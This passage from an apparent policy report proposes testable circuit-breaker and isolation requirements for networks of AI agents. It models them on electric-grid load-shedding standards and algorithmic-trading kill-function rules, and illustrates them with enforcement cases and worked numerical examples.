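Random settings already exist in a limited form. Xetra's *Protective mechanisms in continuous trading* explains that the Frankfurt system's interruptions end at a random moment after a minimum duration, so traders cannot time their orders to the last instant. A breaker for agents could randomize the threshold itself. With a fixed public limit of 1,000 requests a minute, an agent can safely make 999. If the platform draws a new limit between 800 and 1,200 each day, with every value equally likely, an agent that accepts a 5 percent risk of exceeding it can make only 820. However, some days' limits will be too strict and others too loose. Trips may also be too rare to show whether the draws were random, so an auditor would need to inspect the program that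 draws the limits and its records.

To create a public fingerprint of a secret setting, the operator combines the setting with a long random number, runs both through a standard mathematical function, and publishes the resulting code. The random number prevents outsiders from finding the setting by testing every plausible value. Once the operator reveals the setting and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the code matches. A match proves that the operator did not alter the setting after an incident, but not that the setting was sensible or that the breaker used it.

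Another option is to have no sharp threshold. Tomašev and colleagues suggest small charges on interactions between agents, modeled on financial transaction taxes, to discourage floods of cheap requests. If the charge rises gradually with congestion, agents have no single level to rush toward or stay just below, and the operator can publish the whole schedule. But a charge won't stop an attacker who is willing to pay it.

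A performance target would follow PRC-006, which limits how far frequency may stray and leaves the settings to planners. For agents, the target might limit the share of a network that a failure may reach before the breaker contains it. An auditor could test this without publishing the settings, by introducing a fault into a copy of the system and measuring how far it spreads. The auditor would have to vary the fault and keep it secret beforehand, because an operator who knew it could tune the breaker to pass that one test.

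## Grid rules rewritten as testable requirements for AI agents

An auditor can test compliance with the American load-shedding standard because NERC included six things in it. The standard defines a disturbance (a shortage of up to 25 percent), sets a measurable result (limits on frequency and voltage), and names the party responsible for each duty. It also requires dated evidence, a retest at least every five years, and a corrective plan if the design fails.

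A rule that lacks some of these may be impossible to audit. For example, the rule "Every agent platform must have a circuit breaker" specifies a mechanism but no disturbance or result, so a platform whose breaker never trips would comply.

### Binding rules for automated trading

Financial regulators already apply fairly testable rules to trading programs, which act on their owners' behalf. Like AI agents, these programs share an environment with other owners' programs and often act faster than a person can intervene.

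The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Each firm must be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader or client, behind each order. It must also cap the number of messages it sends and count how often a strategy repeats. After a preset number of repeats, an automatic circuit breaker must switch the trading system off until a designated employee turns it back on.

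Stopping must not cause new problems either. Trading firms must be able to shut down an algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions", and their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. A kill function cannot reverse completed trades, and one for AI agents would likewise be unable to reverse actions already taken.

The European Commission requires firms to test their systems once a year with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The tests must not affect live trading, and firms must write a validation report and remedy any deficiencies.

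The American rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. A broker that gives customers access must run these financial controls itself. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

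| Element | Load shedding (PRC-006) | EU trading rule | US trading rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Shortage of up to 25% | Twice the peak of the past six months | None specified |
| Result | Frequency and voltage stay within set limits | Systems and controls withstand the load | Controls are "reasonably designed" |
| Responsible party | Planners and equipment owners | Trading firm | Broker or dealer |
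| Evidence | Dated simulations and records | Validation report | Written procedures, review records, certificate |
| Retest | At least every five years | Every year | Every year |
| Correction | Plan with a schedule | Firm remedies deficiencies | Firm promptly addresses issues |

Both trading rules specify the required result less precisely than PRC-006 does, and firms choose most of their own thresholds. The yearly work seems manageable. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, the SEC estimates that about 500 brokers and dealers each spend 160 hours a year on it.

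### What enforcement has shown

The first American case resembles an agent stuck in a retry loop. On August 1, 2012, faulty code at the broker Knight Capital prevented its order router from registering when customers' orders had been filled, so the router kept sending more. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight lost more than $460 million.

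Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. When Knight had reviewed its controls, it had mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. This is a good reason not to rely on self-assessment alone.

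In May 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The FCA, a British regulator, found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order. No control rejected the whole order, and the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all the alerts in it.

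Two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. Germany's BaFin fined Citigroup's European arm almost €13 million for lacking effective trading limits. Banking Dive reports that this arm had outsourced its monitoring to a London unit of the bank but remained responsible for it.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains what would have stopped such an order. A firm needs "hard blocks", which are limits that traders cannot override or avoid by splitting an order into smaller ones. It should check the combined total of the smaller orders as well as each one, partly to catch programs stuck in a loop. Agents that delegate work need the same check on the combined total of their sub-agents' actions.

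### AI law on automatic halts

An AI agent that trades for an EU investment firm already has to comply with the rules on algorithmic trading, although they do not mention AI. ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a program sets any parameter of an order, such as its price, timing or quantity, even if a person then approves the order.

The EU's AI Act does not yet fill the gap outside trading. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*) moved the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). As adopted in 2024, those duties include letting a person interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. That is a manual stop for one system, whereas a circuit breaker for a network of agents would have to act automatically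 across many of them. Many agents will also fall outside the high-risk category, as algorithmic trading currently does.

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived the "kill switch" idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024. *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) notes that the order does not itself require a shutoff. *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026) adds that agencies had until November 16 to recommend emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models. The recommendations, which are not binding, also had to include ways to place independent verifiers inside AI companies, because of concern that developers currently vouch for themselves.

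In early December 2026, neither the AI Act's high-risk duties nor California's order required anyone to halt agents automatically. The trading rules already do, and rules for other industries may too.

### Terms common to the four drafts

The four draft requirements below are constructed here to show what a testable rule could look like. No regulator has proposed them, and their numbers are illustrative. They share the following terms:

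- The company that deploys the agents or operates the service is responsible, even if a vendor supplies the software. It must be able to suspend an agent without the vendor's consent, as ESMA expects of trading firms.
- The company keeps dated logs of every test and every real trip. Reid and colleagues point out that when several agents share a task, no single record may hold the whole picture, so the logs must be joined.
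- The company repeats the tests every year and after any material change, including a new version of the model. Small changes count together, because a series of them can add up to a material one.
- After a failed test, the company has 30 days to write a corrective plan and 180 days to complete it. Until then it runs at reduced limits.
- An independent auditor repeats at least one test with a fault that the company does not know in advance.

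The fixed deadline avoids a weakness of PRC-006, which lets the planner decide how long corrections may take. The surprise fault addresses the weakness in Knight's review.

### Draft 1: shedding low-priority activity in stages

> Constructed draft: If a service loses 25 percent of the capacity it needs at full demand, its operator must keep the wait under 2 seconds by refusing low-priority requests in stages, and must clear the queue within 60 seconds. At least 30 percent of current traffic must belong to classes that the operator can refuse. Callers must not resend a refused request until the operator permits it.

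The operator has to assign the priorities, or at least limit them, because agents' owners would otherwise mark everything as essential. The operator might shed background research first and payments last.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a second and its capacity falls to 7,500. The queue grows by 2,500 requests a second, so the wait for a new request rises by a third of a second every second. The service has three load-shedding stages, with thresholds at waits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. Each stage refuses 1,000 requests a second, starting 0.5 seconds after the wait crosses its threshold.

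| Stage | Threshold crossed | Refusals start | Wait at that moment | Queue afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 0.67 s | Grows by 1,500 a second |
| 2 | 3.7 s | 4.2 s | 1.10 s | Grows by 500 a second |
| 3 | 10.2 s | 10.7 s | 1.53 s | Shrinks by 500 a second |

The wait peaks at about 1.53 seconds, when 11,500 requests are in the queue. The queue then shrinks by 500 requests a second and clears in 23 seconds, so the service passes.

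This assumes that callers do not resend refused requests. If they resend every one immediately, the service still has to accept 10,000 requests a second. With all three stages active, it receives 10,000 new requests and 3,000 repeats each second, refuses 3,000 and accepts the other 10,000. The wait keeps rising by a third of a second every second and reaches the 2-second limit after 6 seconds.

| Share of refused requests resent at once | Longest wait | Result |
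|---|---|---|
| None | 1.53 s | Passes; queue clears 23 s after the peak |
| 10% | 1.55 s | Passes narrowly; queue clears 58 s after the peak |
| 20% | Exceeds 2 s after about 41 s | Fails |
| 100% | Exceeds 2 s after 6 s | Fails |

With all three stages active, the queue shrinks only if callers resend fewer than one in six refused requests, so the rule must cover callers as well as the service. A platform could enforce this by counting refused requests toward each caller's limit, so that a caller that keeps resending them soon reaches it.

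As on a grid, the operator can restore only as much load as the spare capacity can carry. With capacity still at 7,500 requests a second, the service has room for only 500 more once the queue is empty, so it cannot readmit a stage of 1,000.

Refusing requests can do harm if it stops an agent halfway through a task. An agent might have taken money from one account without yet paying it into another, or copied half of a database before deleting the original. When a relay disconnects a home, restoring the power brings the lights back, but restarting an agent may not undo any damage left by a half-finished task.

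The best reply is to refuse new tasks and let those already under way finish, though this makes shedding slower. If every task lasts 10 seconds and spreads its requests evenly over that time, refusing new tasks takes 10 seconds to have its full effect, and in the example the wait exceeds 2 seconds after about 6.7 seconds. The service would pass if all three stages started half a second after the loss of capacity, because the wait would then peak at about 1.56 seconds. But the wait would be only 0.17 seconds when the stages started, too short to trigger them, so the trigger would have to be the loss of capacity itself.

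Long tasks therefore need safe stopping points too. Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints so that agents can return to a known good state. Tomašev and colleagues want a safe way to interrupt and resume agents' work, including work they have delegated. An operator could then refuse a long task's next step at a checkpoint, and the test could include a check for half-finished payments.

### Draft 2: staying connected under heavy traffic

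> In this constructed draft, a breaker must not trip when the operator replays legitimate traffic at twice the highest rate of the past six months, as long as the wait stays under 0.5 seconds. When the operator adds a looping agent to the same traffic, the breaker must stop that agent within 10 seconds and leave the others running.

The first part corresponds to the loadability rule for relays, and its test level comes from the EU trading rule. The second part is needed because a breaker that never trips would pass the first. The 0.5-second limit prevents a conflict with draft 1, which takes over when traffic exceeds the service's capacity.

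Suppose the busiest moment of the past six months brought 4,000 requests a second. A breaker set to trip at 6,000 would fail the replay at 8,000, even if the service could handle that load. A breaker set to 9,000 would pass the first part but probably fail the second, since one looping agent might add only a few hundred requests a second.

A better trigger is the number of calls an agent makes per request. Knight's router made about 19,000 trades for each customer order. A ceiling of 100 per order would have stopped the router at around half a percent of its eventual volume, and a large number of ordinary customer orders would not have tripped it. Some agents need thousands of calls for one request, so the ceiling has to depend on the type of task.

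Simulated tests are less reliable for agents than for generators because agents are less predictable. A generator's response follows from physics and known settings, but an agent may take a different path each time it gets the same task. It may also react to other agents in ways that replaying old traffic cannot reproduce. A new model might make three times as many calls for the same work, so a breaker tuned to last month's traffic could trip on a healthy agent.

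The breaker can be ordinary software outside the model, with a predictable response to any given sequence of requests. It is less certain which sequences the agents will produce, but repeated tests can reduce that uncertainty. If 59 independent runs produce no failure, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below 5 percent, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 runs without a failure. These figures apply only to the conditions tested, so the operator also has to compare the test with records of real trips.

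Generators have also behaved in ways that grid operators didn't expect. Until the 2016 blackout in South Australia, the grid operator's models did not include the limit on how many voltage dips the state's wind farms would tolerate. The unpredictability of agents is a weak argument against testing them, and a good reason to test them more often than every five years.

### Draft 3: not withdrawing all at once

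> Constructed draft: If a service that agents rely on fails or slows down, no more than 15 percent of an owner's agents may leave it or switch to a substitute in any three-second period. All of an owner's agents may leave at once after a security warning. An owner with too few agents to meet the percentage must use a prescribed random delay instead.

This corresponds to the ride-through rules for generators, which also allow immediate disconnection in extreme conditions. Trading has a partial precedent in EU law, which ESMA notes requires market makers (firms that have agreed to keep offering to buy and sell) to have systems that let them fulfill that agreement at all times.

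Suppose 1,000 agents each send 10 requests a second to one model provider, which fails for 5 seconds. If they all switch to a second provider after 2 seconds, it receives an extra 10,000 requests a second and may fail too. If each agent instead waits for a random time between 2 and 32 seconds, only about 100 have switched by the time the first provider recovers, so the second provider receives only about 1,000 extra requests a second.

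If the first provider stays down, the load on the second grows each second by about 333 requests per second, so the second provider has half a minute to add capacity or start shedding load. However, agents sit idle for an average of 17 seconds before they switch. For urgent work, an owner could reserve capacity with the second provider.

The percentage limit also works without communication between owners. If no owner moves more than 15 percent of its agents in three seconds, the share across all owners cannot exceed 15 percent either. An auditor can therefore test each owner separately.

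Unidentified agents would escape this rule, because auditors could not find their owners. If most agents on a platform are anonymous, those agents could still all leave at the same time even if every known owner complied.

A platform can close part of this gap by controlling which agents it admits. Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent into a market only if its digital identity is tied to a verified legal owner, even if another agent created it. Under the American trading rule, a broker is responsible for controlling the orders of customers it lets into the market, whom the regulator does not supervise directly. A platform that admits anonymous agents could likewise be responsible for them as a group and impose the random delay at its own gateway.

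Makers of popular agent software could also build in the delay by default, as standard internet software does with congestion control. This would cover many anonymous agents, but not those whose owners remove the delay to get ahead of others.

### Draft 4: planned isolation

> Constructed draft: A company must divide its agents into sub-networks in advance and decide whether each will keep running or stop when cut off. Every year, it must run a drill that isolates each sub-network in turn. Nothing may cross the sub-network's boundary more than 5 seconds after isolation begins. A sub-network that keeps running must perform its essential tasks for an hour, and one that stops must reach a safe state within 60 seconds. After reconnection, no task may be lost or carried out twice.

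A company might plan three sub-networks as follows.

| Sub-network | When cut off | What it needs of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Completes or reverses payments under way, then stops | Account records and ordinary software |
| Customer support | Keeps answering for an hour | Access to a model and a copy of the help pages |
| Research | Saves its work and stops | Storage |

Unlike a utility, a company can rehearse this by isolating a copy of its system, and later the real one at a quiet hour. The drill on the real system is useful because a copy includes only the connections its builders knew about. To find leaks, testers can plant a harmless, unique phrase in one sub-network and search for it in the others. The search would probably catch a shared file or tool that nobody had listed as a channel.

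The sub-networks may not be independent even if the boundary works. If all three use the same model provider, an outage stops all of them, and a faulty update can give them all the same error. Suppose each provider is unavailable 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If two sub-networks used different providers that failed independently, both would be down at once for about 13 minutes a year.

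Using different providers helps less with wrong answers. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. A company could pay for two providers and still have sub-networks that make the same mistake.

The rule can still cover outages by requiring that every sub-network can stop safely without a model, using ordinary software to reverse an unfinished payment or save a file. Only sub-networks that have to keep running need a second provider or a model on the company's own computers. The drill should include losing the usual provider. Shared errors remain a problem, because isolation can stop an error from spreading between sub-networks but cannot prevent the same error from arising in each of them.

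### Which drafts could become binding first

Staged shedding is the most ready, followed by the heavy-traffic test, the limit on withdrawal and planned isolation. How ready each one is depends on who controls the agents.

| Draft | One owner | Shared platform | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staged shedding | Ready, including retry limits | Ready where the platform controls access | Services can shed load but cannot make callers wait |
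| 2. Heavy traffic | Ready for breakers that count requests | Nearly ready; needs records of combined traffic | Each service can test only its own breaker |
| 3. Withdrawal | Ready for trials | Needs identified owners or a delay at the gateway | Default settings only |
| 4. Isolation | Safe stopping is nearly ready; running alone needs trials | Needs agreement on who may cut off whom | Not enforceable |

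Draft 1 comes first because online services already shed load based on waiting time, and an operator can create the disturbance and measure the result in under a minute. The least tested part of the draft is stopping long tasks safely. A regulator could start with short tasks, where refusing new work takes effect quickly.

Draft 2's test level has the clearest legal precedent, but the draft is ready only for breakers that count requests or compare them with the original task, not for those that judge answer quality.

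A single owner could install draft 3's random delays in an afternoon. But nobody has established that 15 percent in three seconds is the right limit, and the best figure will depend on how much spare capacity the substitute has. Trials on a few shared platforms could provide evidence for a limit before a regulator sets one.

Isolation comes last because it depends on finding every connection. On a shared platform, companies would also have to agree on the boundaries and on who pays for a drill that interrupts their work. The duty to stop safely could become binding sooner than the rest of draft 4, because the EU already requires trading firms to have a kill function and to shut down without disrupting the market.

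On the open internet, a regulator can set rules for the services that agents use and the companies that sell agent software, but it cannot make an anonymous owner test an agent. In the near term, it could at most require large services to shed load in stages and tell callers how long to wait, and require software makers to make their agents wait that long.
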